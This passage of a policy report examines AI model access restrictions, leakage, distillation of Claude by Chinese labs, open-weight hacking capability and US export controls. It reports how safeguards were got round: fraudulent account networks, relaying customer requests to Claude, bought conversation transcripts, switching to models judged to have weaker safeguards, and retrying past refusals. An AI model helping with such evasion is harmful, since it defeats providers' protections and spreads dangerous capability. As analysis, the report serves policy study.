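Anthropic uses this approach with its Mythos models. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate programmes, and approval for biology leaves the other safeguards in place. By late 2026 both groups could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

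A provider can also use weaker evidence about a customer than a passport. Anthropic has begun to consider "trust signals" from accounts when it refines the classifiers on its Opus models. This could reduce mistaken blocks for established customers without a formal application, though new customers with equally good reasons for their requests may be wrongly blocked more often than established ones.

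### When a powerful customer rejects the limits

Providers have less control over purpose when the customer is a military. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic has said that national security agencies use its models for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

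Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

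The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to an April order from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government's main argument was about authority. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over the head of a software firm. A commander also has reason to worry about depending on a supplier that might object during an operation.

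On the other side, companies are normally free to decide what they sell and on what terms, and the department could have bought from someone else. "Lawful" is also a weak limit on a new technology, since a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it yet. The government that wants to use the model also interprets the law meant to restrain it, and can help change that law.

It is unclear how well Anthropic could have enforced its two prohibitions even if the department had accepted them. The company acknowledges in its system card that it has limited visibility into government use of its models. Its general usage policy forbids using them to incite violence or develop weapons, yet the Congressional Research Service notes reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That may not have broken the policy, since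 planning a raid is different from designing a weapon. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did, and Anthropic may not know how Claude was used.

The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review.

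The ruling makes purpose limits riskier for other suppliers too. A company that insists on them can now lose more than the contract it is negotiating, because the government may also bar its contractors from using the product in their government work. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

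Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A manufacturer might stop because it can't easily prove that Claude played no part in its military work, and its civilian engineers would then lose the model too.

Anthropic's refusal prevents the uses it objected to only if the department cannot get comparable help elsewhere. Three other companies already had contracts of the same size. If one of them supplies an equally capable model for any lawful use, the department can do what Anthropic wanted to prevent, and Anthropic no longer has a contract through which to object.

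## How harm and capability cross a boundary that holds

If another supplier gives the Pentagon the help that Anthropic refused, the use that Anthropic wanted to prevent goes ahead. Nobody has bypassed Anthropic's restriction, because the Pentagon isn't using Claude.

Leakage occurs when harm or capability crosses a boundary even though the restriction holds. Someone may use a copy of the model or a rival model, or ask a person outside the boundary to do the job. Better checks make no difference in these cases, though the provider can use them to respond to evasion, such as when someone reaches the restricted model through a reseller.

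### The leakage rate

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for years. When one region makes its factories pay for their emissions, some production may move to places where emitting is free. The *leakage rate* is the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the cut inside it. If a region cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 27% and global emissions fall by only 73 tonnes.

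Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit and can trade the permits. Across 25 studies that used economic models, the predicted leakage rate ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. Studies of schemes in operation found that some investment and electricity generation had moved elsewhere, but disagreed about trade in goods.

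The carbon leakage rate falls below zero when a climate policy leads companies to develop cleaner technology that other countries then adopt. A restricted AI model can similarly benefit people who aren't allowed to use it. The fixes Mozilla made to Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos Preview protected people who had no access to the model.

Leakage also depends on who joins the scheme. In the studies that Chen and colleagues compared, covering an extra ten percentage points of world emissions lowered the predicted leakage rate by about 4.7 points. Similarly, a restriction that all the leading AI companies adopt should leak less than one company's restriction, because excluded users have fewer alternatives.

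For AI, the leakage rate is the harm that excluded users do by other means, divided by the harm the restriction stopped them from doing with the restricted model. It extends *r* in the formula for harm averted to include copies and displaced activity. The hacking-capable model in the earlier example had a leakage rate of 60%.

The analogy is loose, though. Officials can estimate a factory's emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can measure harm that didn't happen. Moving a steelworks takes years, while anyone can copy a file of model weights in hours, and one copy can supply everybody who wants it. An AI restriction might therefore leak very little for months and then almost completely once a rival publishes its weights. The leakage rate could exceed 100% if the substitute has no safeguards and enables more harm than the restricted model would have. Rivals also build models for their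 own reasons, so predicting leakage largely means predicting what other companies will release.

### How distillation copies a model

To distil a stronger model, called the teacher, a company sends it prompts and saves the answers. The company then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. It can also have the teacher mark the student's work, and train the student to earn better marks. Records of the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the answer.

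Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or only about 1%, to DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three.

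The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

These campaigns began as evasion, because Anthropic did not allow the companies to use Claude. They led to leakage once the companies trained their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic can close every account, but the student model keeps what it learned, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it.

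### The evidence and the responses

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

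The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The company also competes with the firms it accused and used the report to argue for export controls on chips.

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Many commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes the complaint look hypocritical to some people, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

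The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of public evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called it baseless and a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The second point is at least partly true. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's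 weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude on terms that forbid using it to train a competitor.

In September three US security agencies supported the AI companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six firms of distillation and describes it as the core of their strategy. Some of its details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but Anthropic reported the same month that Moonshot sent most of its requests to Anthropic's Opus models.

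American companies disagree about what to do. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse unauthorised data collection with a normal way of developing models. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the accusers have lobbied governments instead of suing.

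### Larger campaigns since February

By June, Anthropic was accusing Alibaba of the largest campaign it had yet seen. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* put this at 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are higher still:

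| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, more than 11 times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the periods differ, so distillation has not necessarily grown that much.

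Some of the companies no longer had to write their own prompts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance data about a single person, but Moonshot had sent the data to Claude.

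Another company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. People had used Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them. A lab that buys transcripts can distil a model without opening an account. A country block can't prevent this even if the provider checks every customer perfectly, because a permitted customer's supplier may be keeping and selling the conversations.

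### What distillation transfers

The companies mostly sought Claude's skills at coding, using tools and logical reasoning. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because general reasoning is useful for both. So a classifier that enforces a purpose restriction by blocking every question about pathogens may still let through the reasoning that makes a student model better at biology.

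A model distilled from Claude does not come with Claude's classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which run on Anthropic's systems. Its developer has to build its own safeguards or do without. No independent study has confirmed how much dangerous capability distillation transfers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the risk.

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' work, while Florian Brand, an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that concerns about it were largely overblown because it takes up only a small part of training. Both could be partly right, since a short final stage of training can improve a model a great deal. The developer of the student model still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it, which limits how much the developer can gain from copying.

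Zhipu's campaign shows that a provider can make its model harder to copy without stopping a similar capability from appearing elsewhere. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Its staff then switched to another American company's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

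Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers may use. This is modest evidence that a short customer list protects a model from copying. But Zhipu seems to have come close to Mythos's capability without copying it.

### How far open-weight models trail

An excluded user may not need a copy if an open-weight model is good enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how good these models are at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each one with earlier closed models to find the most recent one it matches.

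AISI measured the lag behind closed models with two kinds of test. The first had 70 separate tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others for experts with over ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

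The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. But the models were compared under the same conditions, and AISI thinks the comparison may slightly underestimate the open ones. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

Open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

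Other measurements give similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that between January and May, the lag in general ability averaged four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private ones are probably a better guide.

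A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its results don't show how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that open models matched that jump in less than six months, though Epoch's figure implies a little longer.

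### What a few months are worth

Suppose the hacking-capable model in the earlier example would cause the same amount of harm each month for two years if anyone could use it. The restriction prevents about 20% of this harm. Suppose also that an equally good open-weight model appears after six months and every excluded user switches to it. The restriction then prevents about 20% of the harm for the first six months and none for the other 18, which is about 5% of the two-year total.

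This calculation slightly understates the benefit of the restriction. Much of the harm from a new hacking model may come early, before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, in which case the first six months account for more than a quarter of the harm. The provider can also restrict each later model. If the lag stays at six months, excluded attackers will always have tools that are about six months old. They will still get more capable every year, but defenders with access to the restricted models will stay ahead of them.

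However, the provider cannot control the length of the lag, which depends on the rival most willing to publish a capable model. Governments may not control it either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones.

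### Licences that exclude a region

Some developers use licences to try to limit where their open-weight models are used. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not grant individuals living in the European Union, or companies based there, the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. People in the EU may still use products that others have built with the models. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

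These clauses are mainly meant to reduce the developer's legal risk. When Meta decided in 2024 to keep its multimodal models out of the EU, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The clauses work for that purpose because a developer that has refused permission can argue that it never offered the model there.

Regional licence restrictions do very little to contain harm, because the model file works just as well in Berlin as in Texas and the developer can't see where anyone is running it. A German hospital with a legal department will read the licence and choose another model, but a fraudster who is already breaking more serious laws has no reason to care about it. The excluded users who comply are mostly those who would have done no harm, so *f*(1 − *e*) is close to zero, but the licence still causes overblocking.

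### Searches by a neighbouring police force

An excluded user sometimes gets someone else to do the work. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, did the same in 2020. The Washington Post found from police documents that officers in both cities then asked police elsewhere to run photographs of suspects through their systems.

San Francisco's police made at least five such requests, to a regional intelligence centre and the police in nearby Daly City. None produced a match, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Austin's officers received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department and appear to have got some matches, according to the Post's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech*.

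Whether these requests are leakage or evasion depends on the wording of the ban. If it forbids officers only to run searches themselves, the requests comply with it and are leakage, because the activity has moved across the city boundary. If it also forbids them to use results that another force obtains, the requests are evasion. In either case, the suspect faces the same risk of a false match, and the city's voters have no say over the accuracy of the neighbouring force's system.

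Thirteen searches in about four years is a small number, however, roughly one every four months. If Austin's police would otherwise have run 100 searches a year, the ban would have stopped all but about 3% of them. The true rate may be higher, because the documents may not record every request. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." Asking another force takes time and a willing colleague, so officers may save it for serious cases, where a false match could do the most damage.

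When an AI model is hosted, someone excluded from using it can much more easily ask a permitted user for help. A researcher in an excluded country may have a co-author abroad who can put a question to the model and email back the answer. Neither has shared an account, and the provider sees only an approved customer asking a reasonable question.

### When delay is enough

Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this and still argue that delay is valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. By this argument, even a temporary restriction is useful if it gives defenders enough time to make the capability less dangerous when it spreads.

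The delay is long enough if:

time gained > time to get access + time to find and fix the flaw + time to install the fix

Restricting a model gives defenders the time between its release and the day attackers have something comparable, and any leak or successful distillation shortens that time. If defenders have six months, a browser maker that gets access immediately, fixes a flaw in two months and updates most users within another month will protect those users in time. A hospital could still be exposed when the six months end, because it may have to wait four months for a scanner's manufacturer to produce a fix, then another year for a chance to take the scanner out of service.

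The condition applies separately to each system, so a delay can partly succeed. If 80% of the affected computers have the fix when the open-weight model arrives, the restriction has helped protect them, and attackers will look for the rest. Some defenders are likely to be late every time. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, as saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

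Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the update reaches users, and in October 2026 Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn these published fixes into working attacks. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, no provider can refuse such requests. Defenders who use a head start to write hundreds of fixes therefore have to get them installed quickly, because attackers may use the fixes to find flaws in software that hasn't been updated.

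Open-weight models can help defenders too. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers move faster. But a small organisation outside every vetted programme may have access to no capable model except an open-weight one, so it may not begin preparing until the restriction has stopped working.

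Preparation takes longer for some harms than for others. Software companies can send out a fix overnight, but a country preparing for a new pathogen may need to develop a vaccine, build factories and train staff. Six months would make little difference to that country unless it had already started.

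## What export controls show

An AI company can restrict its model by closing accounts and changing its terms. A government can go further and make it a crime to supply a technology to certain countries or customers, or for certain uses. The United States has controlled exports of sensitive technology for decades, and its experience with encryption software, advanced chips and model weights helps explain when such restrictions work.

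### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

Export controls can combine restrictions on place, person and purpose. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, each with a code. For example, advanced AI chips are 3A090 and computers that contain them are 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups, such as D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. A separate Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence even for items that other firms in their country can buy without one. Almost any item needs a licence if it is meant for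 certain uses, such as work on nuclear weapons.

An export can take place without anything leaving the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. If an American chip designer shows controlled blueprints to an Iranian engineer in its Texas office, it needs the same licence as if it had sent them to Iran. The release is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, according to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people. Universities, research institutes and computer companies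 are among the usual applicants for deemed export licences.

BIS has been less strict about remote use. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with that power. In 2014 it added that a provider does not export software by letting people use a program on its servers without downloading it. Latham & Watkins credits the second opinion with letting online software grow quickly, because providers did not have to treat every customer's use as a possible export. The same reasoning would leave most use of hosted AI models outside export control, although in 2026 a dispute arose over whether answering a prompt can be an export.

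BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. A senior BIS official privately informs the company of an unacceptable risk, such as diversion, and the company then needs BIS's approval for the transactions the letter covers (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*). Ignoring the letter is as serious as breaking any other licence requirement, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025).

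BIS can issue a letter much faster than a new regulation, and withdraw it just as fast. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, received one on 23 May 2025 that restricted its sales to China. BIS withdrew the requirement 40 days later, on 2 July, and Cadence began restoring its customers' access, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). A letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS had to write separately to the other two main suppliers, Synopsys and Siemens. This approach would be impractical in an industry with hundreds of suppliers.

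### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign communications. Companies could get quick approval to export weaker software, with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number.

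Netscape therefore made two editions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else. The strong edition was enough trouble to get that many Americans used the weak one too. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a message encrypted with the export edition. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

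Foreign customers could soon buy stronger encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods that American companies could not freely export.

Anyone could also copy the mathematics. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the software from it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption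 program, sued the government, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

In January 2000 the US government let companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most countries, after a single technical review of each product. People could post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government.

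While they lasted, the controls worked best on products that a few large American companies supplied to the mass market, such as browsers, because those companies had offices, lawyers and a lot to lose. Millions of people abroad used weak encryption for years because it came with their software. The controls had much less effect on people with a strong reason to hide something, who could download PGP or buy a foreign product. In 1998, 33 countries agreed on common limits for mass-market encryption, but they exempted public-domain software, and some governments enforced the limits only loosely.

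The weak editions caused harm long after the rules changed. Many website operators kept supporting export-grade encryption so that old browsers could connect, then forgot to turn it off. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) described an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controls part of the network makes a modern browser and website use an old export-grade key. The attacker could break such a key in hours for about $100 of rented computing. About a quarter of secure web servers were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the National Security Agency's public website. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) found a similar flaw that affected 8.4% of the million most popular websites.

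The controls failed to keep strong encryption in the country, and the weakness intended for foreigners also affected Americans. An AI provider that gives excluded users a less capable chatbot does not necessarily repeat this mistake, because the chatbot does not create a security hole in anyone else's system. The risk is greater if the provider weakens something that other people rely on. For example, if it made a model write less secure code for customers in certain countries, that code could end up in products used everywhere.

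### Advanced chips since 2022

Chips are far easier to control than code. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers want. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A server with eight of the chips weighs about 130 kg. Smugglers have to physically move every chip, whereas a single copy of the encryption program PGP could be duplicated to supply a whole country.

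The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its main chip export controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first version restricted chips that were both fast at calculating and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip at the time but exchanged data more slowly. Nvidia sold the H800 legally in China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The 2023 revision also covered the H800.

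American policy has since changed direction more than once. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its more powerful H200 to approved customers in China (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and would probably incur a 25% tariff there.

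Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. In the previous quarter it had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips. Congress was preparing to ban sales of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips for at least 18 months.

The controls also depend on allies, because TSMC and ASML are not American companies. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of some chip-making machines to China, but less strictly than Washington would like. A bill called the MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to match US controls. During negotiations, its sponsors replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get US permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue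 to come from China, which helps explain why agreement has been difficult. In July, Beijing denounced the bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How many chips reach China anyway

Some chips get through export controls, but the number is very uncertain. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

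Other reports are consistent with this range but do little to narrow it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion in restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000, including a share of the server, that is about 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate.

A single large customer can change the estimate greatly. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At the same assumed price, $12 billion would buy about 240,000 chips, more than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. But the figure covers all the deals, and only some of the chips may have gone to China.

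Knowing where chips are would be more useful than estimating how many have gone missing. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia has already announced that it will require some foreign data-centre customers to install software that can track its chips for US government audits.

### Renting chips abroad

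Until recently, a Chinese company could use the same chips without smuggling them, by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and accessing them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. But under the 2009 opinion, renting out the computing power was not an export, so Chinese companies still gained the capability even though the rules were followed.

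On 19 November 2026 an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it, closed much of this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on physical shipments.

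The rule still controls the chips rather than the rental. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The rule also applies if the data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

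"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. BIS counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold just by splitting one cluster among several buildings.

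DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would be almost three times the threshold. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on its cluster. On 760 chips of the same speed, it would take about five months. So the threshold slows a training run of that size but doesn't prevent it. However, V3 dates from 2024, and leading models now need much more computing power.

The threshold also shows which harms the rule is meant to reduce. The rule makes it harder for a large Chinese company to train a leading model, but it does nothing to stop a criminal from running an existing open-weight model, because that takes only a server or two.

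The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, and it also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian hospital group that wants its own servers now has to wait for a licence because other buyers in its country might pass chips on. This is a form of overblocking, though the group can still rent computing power from an exempt American company.

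Data-centre operators have to investigate who owns their customers, including indirect owners, as Anthropic does under its ownership rule, and they run into the same problems with minority stakes and hidden control. But BIS has leverage that a software company lacks, because a data centre needs new chips every few years and can get the best ones only from a handful of suppliers. The threat of future restrictions therefore matters even to an operator outside American jurisdiction. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

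It is too early to say how well the rule will work, because by early December it had been in force for little more than two weeks, and existing arrangements could continue until February. Lawyers were also arguing over the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims "contestable".

### The Remote Access Security Act

Supporters of tighter control wanted Congress to settle the question. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, wherever the item is, including inside the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga summarised the argument for it: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The bill covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to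 national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate. As of its last update in June, Congress Docket's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), listed no action after 13 January.

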